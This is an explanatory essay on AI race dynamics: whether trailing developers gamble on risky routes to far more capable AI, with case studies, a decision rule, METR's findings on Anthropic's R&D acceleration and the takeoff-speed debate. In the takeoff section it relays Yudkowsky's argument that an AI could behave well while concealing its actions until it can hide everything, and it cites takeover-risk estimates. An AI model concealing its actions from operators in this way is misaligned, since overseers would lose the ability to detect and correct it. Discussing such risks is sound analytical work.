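The larger the prize relative to the cost of staying in the race, the further behind the follower can fall before it stops gambling and drops out. If it couldn't take the risky action, it would drop out as soon as it fell slightly behind. A developer that expects the winner of the AI race to gain enormous power might therefore keep gambling well past the point where a company interested only in next year's sales would give up.

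An AI company that drops out could sell cheaper models or build products on someone else's. This is less drastic than dropping out in Liu's model, because the company can return to the frontier later if it still has money, chips and staff. Liu's model also doesn't include catastrophe. It explains why a developer that has fallen behind would accept a high chance of failure, but a project that is likely to fail is not necessarily dangerous. Betting on an unproven training method is a technical risk, and it is also a safety risk if the developer skips tests or if the method could produce a system that the developer doesn't know how to control.

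### Gambling for resurrection

In finance, a failing company may take risks because someone else will pay if they go wrong. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million but has assets worth only $95 million. If nothing changes, its shareholders get nothing. A risky investment has a 30% chance of raising the assets to $120 million and a 70% chance of reducing them to $75 million.

| | Shareholders' expected gain | Expected loss to depositors or their insurer |
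|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 5 million |
| Take the risk | 6 million | 17.5 million |

The investment loses 6.5 million dollars on average, but the shareholders still benefit from it because they have nothing left to lose. Economists call making such an investment "gambling for resurrection".

They often apply the idea to American savings and loan associations, which mainly made home loans. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, these lenders had to pay depositors more than they earned on their old loans. According to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the US bank deposit insurer (the FDIC), 415 of them were insolvent at the end of 1982. Closing them early in 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but the fund that insured their deposits had only $6.3 billion. Regulators relaxed the rules and let many stay open, hoping interest rates would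 fall. The crisis eventually cost about $160 billion, though fraud and falling property prices also contributed.

Failing companies do not always gamble. *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2019) examined thousands of US commercial banks in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014. It counted a bank as distressed if it was in the bottom tenth both for capital and for a measure of how easily losses could wipe out that capital. Over the following year, these banks typically cut dividends, reduced their lending and became safer on several measures of risk. Possible reasons include managers' concern for their reputations, the threat of depositors withdrawing their money, and pressure from regulators. The wider evidence is mixed, and the paper cites another study in which banks whose share prices had slumped tended to take more risk.

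The closest match among AI companies would be a start-up that needs a breakthrough to raise its next round of funding. Courts can take only what a company owns, so a developer whose value falls from $1 trillion to $100 billion has $900 billion less to lose in a catastrophe. Meta and Google, by contrast, can fall behind in AI and still own very profitable businesses that a disaster would put at risk.

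### An experiment with a simulated AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each participant playing a company. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so its expected length was nine rounds.

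A safe move earned a player 1 point if the opponent also played safe and 0.6 if the opponent played unsafe. An unsafe move earned 2.4 points if the opponent played safe and 2 if the opponent also played unsafe. Whoever had gone further at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 points each.

Unsafe moves also created a risk of losing everything, which applied only to players who won or tied. The researchers set the maximum risk at 10, 60 or 90 percent for different groups, and a player's own risk was that maximum multiplied by the share of their moves that were unsafe. With a maximum of 60 percent, a player who chose unsafe moves half the time faced a 30 percent risk.

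The next table works out the expected earnings from some simple plans in a nine-round race.

| Player's plan | Opponent's plan | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One unsafe move | Always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always unsafe | Always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always safe | Always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

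A single unsafe move was enough to beat an opponent who always played safe, and it added little risk even at the 90 percent maximum. Once one player was ahead, the other had to play unsafe to catch up. A player who expected to lose also risked no setback by playing unsafe, because only winners and tied players could suffer one. The rules therefore gave trailing players a strong reason to take risks.

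### What the players did

The results supported neither of the two predictions the researchers had registered before collecting the data. One was that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason to expect a difference. For a short race in which unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, its model predicts that unsafe behaviour will spread when the risk is below about 78 percent and safe behaviour will spread when it is higher. In the experiment, however, players in both groups chose the unsafe option about 56 percent of the time from the second round onward.

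They also expected that people's general willingness to take risks would predict their choices in the race. Before the race, each participant chose one of six coin-flip gambles, ranging from a guaranteed sum to a large but uncertain one. That choice did not predict how they played.

The group with a 10 percent maximum, which the researchers added later, chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time. This was significantly more often than the other two groups when the researchers compared players' averages, but not when their statistical models accounted for events during the race.

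Those models covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. In the main analysis, the strongest predictor of an unsafe move was the opponent's previous move. If the opponent had just played unsafe, a player's odds of doing the same were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. This analysis was exploratory, and in the model the researchers had registered in advance, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The strongest predictor in that model was the player's own last move, and players who had just played unsafe were less likely to do so again.

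The evidence that falling behind makes people take risks is even weaker, despite the paper's title. It also comes from exploratory analysis, and the direction of the estimated effect depends on which other variables the statistical model includes.

| Version of the model | Change in the odds of an unsafe move for each extra step of lead | Statistically significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| Position and both players' last moves | +11% | No |
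| The same, plus the player's first move | +7% | No |
| Effect of position varies with the last moves | −21% if both had just played safe | No |
| The same, plus the player's first move | −26% if both had just played safe | Yes, narrowly (p = 0.048) |

Only the last version clearly supports the claim, and only when both players had just played safe. When a player had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, the same version implies that each extra step of lead raised that player's odds of playing unsafe again by about 19 percent.

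Players get ahead by playing unsafely, so those in the lead may be people who prefer to play that way. This would hide any tendency for leaders to become more careful. A better test would assign leads at random at the start of the race.

The experiment also left out shared danger, the feature of AI development that matters most here. Players who took risks could lose their own earnings but could not harm their opponents. Shared danger might make a trailing player more careful, since a reckless attempt to catch up could destroy what the player would keep by coming second. But it might make little difference to a player who thinks the leader has already created most of the danger. People playing for a few pounds may also behave differently from a company's board. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people respond to a rival's recklessness than that people who fall behind are reckless.

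### Three developers under pressure

Meta had clearly fallen behind by the spring of 2025. Its Llama 4 models, released that April, were "widely panned as a dud" (Fortune, 2026). Critics alleged that Meta had trained them on the answers to public tests, which a Meta executive denied. In June 2025, Meta paid 14.3 billion dollars for 49 percent of Scale AI, a data company, and put Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang in charge of a new laboratory. Meta also offered researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Life After Llama*.

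The new team spent nine months rebuilding Meta's model from scratch, The Next Web reported in *Meta's Muse Spark is here* (2026). The result, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and was competitive with the leading models without beating them across the board. An updated version in July still trailed Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models on one coding measure, Fortune (2026) reported. In September, Meta said a third version had caught up with both companies, according to Wheatley's *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

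Meta took a financial risk. Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, describes a bet of more than 100 billion dollars and quotes the chief financial officer's warning that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Meta also took some technical risk by replacing both its team and its model. The newsletter Understanding AI doubted that the new team had the post-training skills to match the leaders. But Meta mostly adopted what had worked for its rivals, including reasoning methods and a closed model, whereas Cabral's laggard would have tried something different. Nothing in these accounts shows that Meta accepted more safety risk to catch up, and keeping the model closed makes it harder for outsiders to remove its safeguards.

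xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, started years behind OpenAI and Google and tried to catch up mainly by building faster. By its own account, it built a data centre with 100,000 chips in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days in 2024, and doubled the number of chips in another 92. This was a large financial gamble, but on a familiar method: more compute.

There is more evidence of safety risk at xAI than at Meta. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the safety report that leading developers usually publish with a new model, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company. xAI published a report the following month. But this doesn't prove that xAI delayed the report because it was behind. By then Grok 4 was among the strongest models on several tests, and the company's culture might explain the delay equally well.

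OpenAI was only slightly behind, if at all, when Sam Altman declared a "code red" in December 2025. Google had just released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's models on many tests. Altman told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postpone other work, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than two weeks later, and the press reported that executives had overruled some employees who wanted more time to improve it. That suggests haste, but the press did not report that OpenAI had skipped safety tests. The company moved people from side projects to its main product, which is closer to the extra effort that Harris and Vickers expect in a close race than to a gamble with a low chance of success.

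| Developer | Spent more, or moved resources | Technical risk | Safety risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta after Llama 4 | Yes, on a very large scale | Some: new team and rebuilt model | No clear sign of an increase |
| xAI | Yes, mostly on compute | Modest: a familiar method at greater scale | Some: late safety report for Grok 4 |
| OpenAI's "code red" | Moved staff to ChatGPT | Little | Possible: a hurried release |

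All three responded to pressure by investing more in methods that already worked. Spending alone does not distinguish them from the leading developers, who were also spending heavily. Public accounts like these would not include secret projects, or failed ones that a company never announced.

### Advances by leaders

Some of the largest recent advances came from developers that were already at or near the front. OpenAI was a leader when it released its reasoning model o1, and Anthropic was among the leaders when it developed Claude Mythos Preview.

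A developer that has fallen behind may want a breakthrough more than the leaders do but be less able to produce one. Leaders have more money and better internal models, and if an experiment fails, they can lose part of their lead and still be ahead.

One exception is OpenAI, which was much smaller than Google when it overtook the company by betting on ever larger transformer models. Cabral's theory would suggest roughly this outcome for a laggard that concentrates on something the leader has neglected.

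A field with one leader has several laggards, so one of them may succeed even if each has a poor chance. If five laggards each tried a different idea with an independent 10 percent chance of working, there would be a 41 percent chance that at least one succeeded. If all five tried the same idea, and it worked either for all of them or for none, the chance would be 10 percent. Laggards that copy the leader's methods, as Meta and xAI largely did, are therefore less likely to produce a sudden jump than laggards that each pursue a different idea.

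## How much depends on believing there is a route to far more capable AI?

The likelihood of a jump depends on whether developers believe they have a method that might produce far more capable AI, as well as on how badly they want to win. A developer that knows of no such method will still advance in ordinary steps, even if competition makes it want to jump ahead and it hires more researchers and buys more chips.

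### When an attempt is worth making

A simple rule shows how strong that belief has to be. A developer that wants the best result on average should attempt a jump if

p[(1 − q)G − qL] > C.

- p is the chance that the route works.
- q is the chance of a catastrophe if it works.
- G is what the developer gains from a safe success, compared with carrying on in steps.
- L is the developer's own loss from a catastrophe.
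- C is the cost of the attempt, which the developer pays whatever happens.

Suppose G and L are both 100, C is 10 and q is 10 percent. A working route is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80 on average, so the developer should make the attempt if p is above 10/80, or 12.5 percent. If the developer would lose 500 in a catastrophe instead, a working route is worth 40 on average and the threshold rises to 25 percent.

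| Chance of catastrophe if the route works (q) | Threshold for p if L is 100 | Threshold for p if L is 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 30% | 25% | Never worth attempting |
| 50% | Never worth attempting | Never worth attempting |

An attempt can be worth making even if the route will probably fail. At the 12.5 percent threshold, the developer breaks even on average although seven attempts in eight fail. But if q is high enough, even certainty that the route will work doesn't justify an attempt, because success itself has a negative expected value.

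Rivalry affects the rule mainly by raising G, since a developer that would otherwise fall behind gains more by succeeding. If rivalry doubles G to 200, the threshold falls from 12.5 percent to 5.9 percent. For a route with a 1 percent chance of working to be worth trying, G would have to be more than 1,100. If the route has no chance of working, a developer that tries it loses 10 however large G is. Only a developer that expects the winner to gain something like permanent dominance has reason to try a route that is very unlikely to work.

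The rule also affects how worried other people should be. An attempt causes a catastrophe with probability p × q. Someone who gives a route a 1 percent chance of working, and accepts the 10 percent figure for q, should put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent and expect the developer to waste its money. It makes little sense to dismiss a company's plan as hype and also call it a grave threat. A small chance of an enormous harm still matters, though, because a 0.1 percent chance of losing 10 trillion dollars is an expected loss of 10 billion dollars.

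The developer that goes ahead will often be the one most optimistic about the route. Suppose five developers examine a route that is not worth attempting, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of overrating it. The chance that at least one of them tries it is then 67 percent. If that developer has overrated p, the likely result is an expensive failure. If it has underrated q, the route may well work, which would be much worse than a failure.

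### Scaling laws and the early bets

Developers usually come to believe in a route by seeing a small version work and finding a pattern that seems to extend to a larger one. Scaling laws gave them such a pattern. In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a language model's error fell smoothly as they increased its size, data and compute. Some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude.

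When a developer uses compute efficiently, the model's error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Ten times as much compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a fall of 11 percent. Halving the error would take about a million times as much compute. Even so, small reductions in error have already brought noticeable gains in what models can do.

OpenAI had begun to bet on scale before the paper appeared. Its 2019 model, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, had 175 billion and could attempt many new tasks after seeing a few examples. Google had more money and more chips at the time, so resources alone don't explain why OpenAI moved first. OpenAI's leaders appear to have assigned p a higher value than Google's did.

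They were right about the general direction but partly wrong about the method. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of training data. DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed a model four times its size that had used about the same compute, because Chinchilla had trained on over four times as much text.

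Scaling laws give developers good reason to expect a modest gain, and developers can check the trend on small runs before paying for a large one. The laws give much weaker reason to expect a jump. A developer that relied on scale alone would need a run perhaps a hundred times larger than its last, which few companies could afford. It could then expect a 21 percent reduction in training error, but the scaling law would not show which new abilities would follow.

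### AI systems that do AI research

Recursive self-improvement now gives developers a stronger reason to believe in a route to much greater capability. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic has said Claude increasingly helps it build newer and more advanced versions of Claude. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up, which suggests he thinks this route could lead to much more capable AI.

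Anthropic has been less definite about how fast the process is going. In a public risk report in August, it described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was more tentative. It gave a central estimate of just under 2x, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though the company also considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2x. METR, the outside evaluator, read the private version and calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97x.

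The number 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it to define a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might be about to meet the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, it said that it had met it, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

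### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks up to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work.

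METR's main published measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI capability index. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| METR's estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
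| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement about Anthropic | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

If the main estimate is right, Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. But the figure for all developers is 1.4, which leaves some doubt. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its rivals do. The tests are also becoming too easy for the strongest models, and METR is unsure how closely they track real-world ability.

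METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the present acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. If the pace has doubled, this implies a rise of about a fifth without AI. METR is confident that training compute, which did not grow faster than before, was not the cause. It also found that AI cannot yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

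Outsiders can't check the central conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. It also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capability and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. This is a serious gap because the danger of moving quickly depends on whether safety research keeps up.

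Anthropic said the redactions protected information "that could accelerate other AI developers". It evidently believes it has methods worth hiding, which is some evidence about how it would estimate p, but not evidence that those methods would produce a jump. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave it commercial reasons to keep its methods secret.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If so, Anthropic crossed the threshold some months before it told anyone, and a rival with no outside evaluator could cross it without any public sign.

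### How far the acceleration might go

If its pace of progress doubled, a developer would make a year's worth of its earlier progress in six months, which is not yet a jump. Making that much progress in two months would take six times the earlier pace. Whether research reaches that speed depends on how much harder each new improvement is to find and how much more the improved systems help.

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argues that a doubled pace already implies a much larger speed-up for researchers. Capability grows through more training compute and better methods. If compute supplied a third of the earlier progress and keeps growing as before, methods must improve 2.5 times as fast for the overall pace to double, or 3 times as fast if compute supplied half. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

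Better methods require both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experimental compute is no greater than it would otherwise have been, speeding up methods by 2 to 3 times requires speeding up research work by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 because the easiest improvements have already been made.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits but is weak support. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) criticised the sample size and framing of the company's staff survey, and noted that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. The equal weighting in Cotra's sum also matters. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and nothing can replace the other half, even instant coding only doubles output. This point about bottlenecks comes up in a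 discussion of an estimate by Kwa, a METR researcher, who acknowledges that colleagues disagree with the estimate.

The next table uses illustrative numbers to show how sensitive the outcome is. In every row, one more year's worth of progress at the earlier pace takes six months. The rows differ only in how that time changes with each further year's worth.

| Time for each further year's worth of progress | Time for eight years' worth | Time for the eighth alone |
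|---|---|---|
| 30% less than the one before | 19 months | 2 weeks |
| 10% less than the one before | 34 months | 3 months |
| The same | 48 months | 6 months |
| 10% more than the one before | 69 months | 12 months |

In the top row, the developer makes jumps without ever deciding to attempt one. Each step costs little more than the last and produces a useful system, so a board that applied the decision rule to one step at a time might approve all of them. Self-improvement differs in this way from a single enormous training run, for which somebody has to commit the money in advance. One year of data from a single company cannot show which row is closest to the truth.

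Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, interviewed two people who disagree about how far AI can speed up research. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that better AI systems could keep speeding up research for long with a fixed stock of chips and real-world data. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20 percent chance within three years and puts the median date for full automation at 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50 percent and thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027.

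Others fall in between. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 percent and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the default. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but argues that models are less productive at work because they still lack basic learning abilities.

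These forecasts cover the whole industry, so they only roughly approximate one developer's estimate of p. Even so, Erdil's range includes the 12.5 percent threshold and falls entirely below the 25 percent one. A developer that shared Erdil's doubts might reasonably try this route if it had little to lose, but not if its loss from a catastrophe would be five times its potential gain.

### Will someone have built a slightly worse version first?

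Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined its board, argued in 2018 that a sudden leap to extremely powerful AI is unlikely. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent system, somebody will probably have built a slightly worse one, which should already have changed the world almost as much. Christiano therefore predicted that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The economy now takes about 25 years to double, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the debate. Under Christiano's prediction, growth would rise from about 3 percent a year to 19 percent before it reached 100 percent.

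If Christiano is right, the last step to very powerful AI is less tempting and less dangerous than it looks. Rivals will have systems nearly as good, so the developer that takes the step gains only a small lead. Everyone will also have had some practice controlling systems almost as strong. Both G and q in the decision rule are therefore smaller.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of an AI catastrophe, answered the argument point by point in a discussion published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He accepts that there will always be some earlier version, but thinks it is a mistake to assume that a system with 95 percent of the necessary ideas will have close to 95 percent of the effect.

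A small insight can matter a great deal. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, added little to existing AI methods but still exceeded the trend of progress in computer Go. A developer that kept such an insight secret could pull far ahead of rivals who knew almost everything else. Yudkowsky adds that a slightly worse system may not produce a result exciting enough to persuade a board to spend 100 million dollars on a larger version. The idea may therefore exist at a small scale for some time, and the jump comes when somebody pays to scale it up.

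Some effects also appear only past a threshold. The first nuclear reactor, in Chicago, was almost able to sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did, but an almost critical reactor produces very little power. Yudkowsky thinks concealment could work the same way. An AI system that could hide 95 percent of what it was doing would have reason to wait to act until it could hide everything, because its operators would notice the other 5 percent. Its developer might see good behaviour until then.

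The remaining reply is that AI systems could automate research and so help build their successors. In Yudkowsky's example, a company's AI helps to build smaller systems, then a better version of itself, and the excited company gives the new version ten times as much computing time. Each stage has a slightly weaker predecessor, but that predecessor may be only weeks old, and nobody outside the company has seen it.

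They also disagree about human evolution. Yudkowsky points out that chimpanzees have nearly all of humans' biological equipment but far less than a tenth of their impact. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build power stations, so the ability could appear suddenly as a side effect. AI developers, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful, and people who work directly on a quality usually improve it gradually.

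Yudkowsky's examples show that steady progress in a technology doesn't guarantee steady progress in its effects, but they don't show that AI has a threshold where its effects would suddenly jump. Yudkowsky presents self-improvement as one of several possibilities. Christiano's argument is weakest when one company can keep the slightly worse version to itself, because the rest of the world gets no practice with it.

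### What the evidence up to 2026 shows

AI progress so far has accelerated, with a few jumps along the way. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined, and that separate trends for reasoning models and earlier models best described the data. Reasoning models brought a one-off gain and then improved two to three times as fast as earlier models had. A new method therefore produced a small jump, as Yudkowsky's argument about insights would suggest, but many developers soon had the method, and there were still plenty of intermediate systems to study.

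Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could see steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview. When the internal models are included, the jump looks like part of a general acceleration. The slightly worse versions that Christiano describes did exist, but many were inside the company.

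Forecasters have also found the pace of progress hard to anticipate. In January 2026, Cotra expected that by the end of the year the best models would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. The leading model at the time managed tasks of about five hours. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after that model, had reached about 12 hours. That would be roughly three times the long-run rate of improvement, but the uncertainty range was 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true gain could have been tiny or enormous.

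The world economy is not yet growing fast enough to double in four years, which fits Yudkowsky's expectation that economic output will stay on trend until very late. Christiano could still be right, because he predicted the order of two events that have not happened yet. But his timeline has become much shorter. In a November interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one in three chance that superintelligence will arrive within a year if developers do not slow down. If it then transformed the economy quickly, there would be no time for the four-year doubling to come first.

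Christiano wants developers to pause further progress in algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft, and is not using this forecast to argue for a jump. In the same interview, Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year nearer 10 percent than 1 percent, and significantly higher than 10 percent if developers went at full speed. If a takeover would require superintelligence, these figures imply that q is at least 30 percent. In the table of thresholds, a developer that shared both estimates would make the attempt if a catastrophe meant a loss of 100 to it, since one in three is above the threshold of 25 percent. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 500, the developer should never try.

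Strong belief in a route can make a person more cautious if they also think the danger is high. The developer most likely to gamble is one that thinks the route will probably work and that its safety methods are good enough.

### Companies founded on another route

Some companies exist because their founders believed in a route that the large developers were neglecting. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They called it a "straight-shot" laboratory, meaning that it would work directly on safe superintelligence and sell nothing until it had built it, to protect its research from commercial pressure.

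The company raised about $1 billion in 2024 and $2 billion in 2025, when investors valued it at $32 billion although it had no product. These investors did not need much confidence in the plan. An investor who bought shares at that valuation and expected the company to be worth $1 trillion if it succeeded and nothing if it failed would break even at a 3.2 percent chance of success, ignoring the effect of later share issues. This calculation leaves out almost all of the harm a catastrophe would do.

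A straight shot has mixed effects on safety. A company without customers has no launch dates or quarterly sales targets to meet. But it also can't learn from releasing weaker systems and finding their faults, and the public has no chance to prepare.

By November 2025, Sutskever had come to see some force in these objections. In an interview with Patel that month, he still saw merit in avoiding the commercial race but said the plan might change, partly because the work could take longer than expected and partly because people need to see powerful AI to understand it. He also argued that the years of easy gains from scale were ending and that progress would again depend on new ideas. On this view, a company with 3 billion dollars could compete with much richer rivals, because those rivals use much of their compute to serve customers. He expected that building a system that learns as well as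 a human would take 5 to 20 years, which is a long time for investors to wait without a product.

Reflection AI, founded in 2024 by two former DeepMind researchers, changed course more visibly. It began with the idea that autonomous coding systems would lead to superintelligence. In October 2025 it raised $2 billion to build frontier models, a more conventional plan except that anyone could download them.

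Newer companies are trying other routes. Yann LeCun, who thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build systems that learn from their own experience instead of from human text. Each founder has, in effect, assigned a low p to the mainstream route and a higher p to a different one. If one of them is right, rivals may have few intermediate systems of that type to learn from, and safety methods designed for language models may not work on such systems.

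## Would a developer take such a gamble casually?

Even a developer that believes in a route to far more capable AI will rarely commit a large training run to it casually, because so much money is at risk. Developers try the plan on small models, forecast how the full-sized one will perform, and stop if the run goes wrong. They have no equally good way to prepare for the safety risk. A developer can think hard about the danger and still have little evidence about it, because most of its preparation shows whether the model will work, not whether it will be safe.

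### How developers prepare a large run

Final training runs account for a small part of developers' spending on research compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, artificial training data and basic research. Final runs made up 12 percent of research compute spending at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies.

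A team with plenty of compute tries its ideas on a model with perhaps 1 billion parameters, keeps those that work, and repeats the process at 8, 64 and 300 billion. Yi Tay, chief scientist of the start-up Reka and formerly of Google, describes this method in Latent Space's *The 10,000x Yolo Researcher Metagame*. Scaling laws fitted to the small runs then give a rough prediction of the large model's performance. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told Kantrowitz (2025), *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, that the company had projected GPT-4.5's performance from all the models it had trained before. *GPT 4.5*, a set of technical notes on the model, quotes a staff member as saying that the company also carried out "very large de-risking runs" first.

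Once the run starts, engineers watch the error and regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints. If something breaks, they can go back to the last good copy. Chen told Kantrowitz that OpenAI often stops a run, works out what is happening and restarts it. But the warning signs are hard to read. One member of the GPT-4.5 team recalled that about half the runs that looked really bad turned out to be fine.

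Stopping failing runs early saves a lot of money. Suppose a run costs $500 million and has a 40 percent chance of failing. A developer that finished every run would waste $200 million per run on average. If it could recognise and stop three-quarters of the failing runs a tenth of the way through, its average waste would fall to $65 million.

### Changing everything at once

Some researchers skip much of this preparation. Jason Wei, then at OpenAI, described the "yolo run" (from "you only live once"), in which a researcher builds an ambitious new model without first testing its parts separately. The researcher relies on intuition to choose the settings and anticipate problems.

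Such a run can easily fail. If a researcher makes ten changes at once, each with an independent 90 percent chance of working, all ten will work only 35 percent of the time. After a failure, the team may not know which change to blame. But testing one change at a time is slow and can miss how changes affect each other. Wei had several times seen a colleague succeed on the first or second try and produce a leading model. Wei thought such runs could move a team ahead when everyone else was stuck, but gave no count of the failures, which people are less likely to remember.

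Reka made yolo runs because it couldn't afford the alternative with about $60 million in funding and fewer than five people working on pre-training. Tay said its runs "fortunately turned out well". Reka's largest model entered a well-known public ranking in seventh place in 2024.

The yolo run is the closest thing in ordinary practice to a deliberate attempt at a jump. The risk that Wei and Tay describe is technical, even though such a run can look casual. A researcher who guesses a new model's settings can still test the model thoroughly before anyone uses it.

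### What large runs cost, and two that disappointed

The most expensive training run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023, according to Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's estimates in *The price of the frontier*. Epoch AI had earlier projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

Budgets have grown much faster. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A $500 million run would have exceeded its compute budget for 2023, but would now take about 5 percent of the budget for a single quarter.

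A leading developer can therefore lose one run without endangering the company. The less an attempt costs relative to the possible gain, the lower the chance of success needed to justify it. The larger financial gamble is on chips and data centres. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, compared with $131 billion on hand.

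Meta's Behemoth, which was never released, shows how many resources a failed training run can consume. The largest of the Llama 4 models, it had 2 trillion parameters and used 288 billion at a time. Meta trained it with 32,000 chips on more than 30 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, according to the technical notes *Llama 4*. Meta postponed its release from April 2025 to June, then to the autumn or later, while its engineers struggled to improve it, according to Engadget's *Meta's 'Behemoth' Llama 4 model might still be months away*.

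Two accounts of what went wrong give different causes, but both suggest too little preparation. According to Analytics India Magazine, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Meta had made two important changes in the middle of the run: the method for choosing which parts of the model handle each token, and the source of the training data. Meta then struggled to clean the new data. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, gave an earlier cause in an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Meta's Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*. He said that Meta had put all its best ideas into Llama 3, which left nobody exploring new methods for Llama 4.

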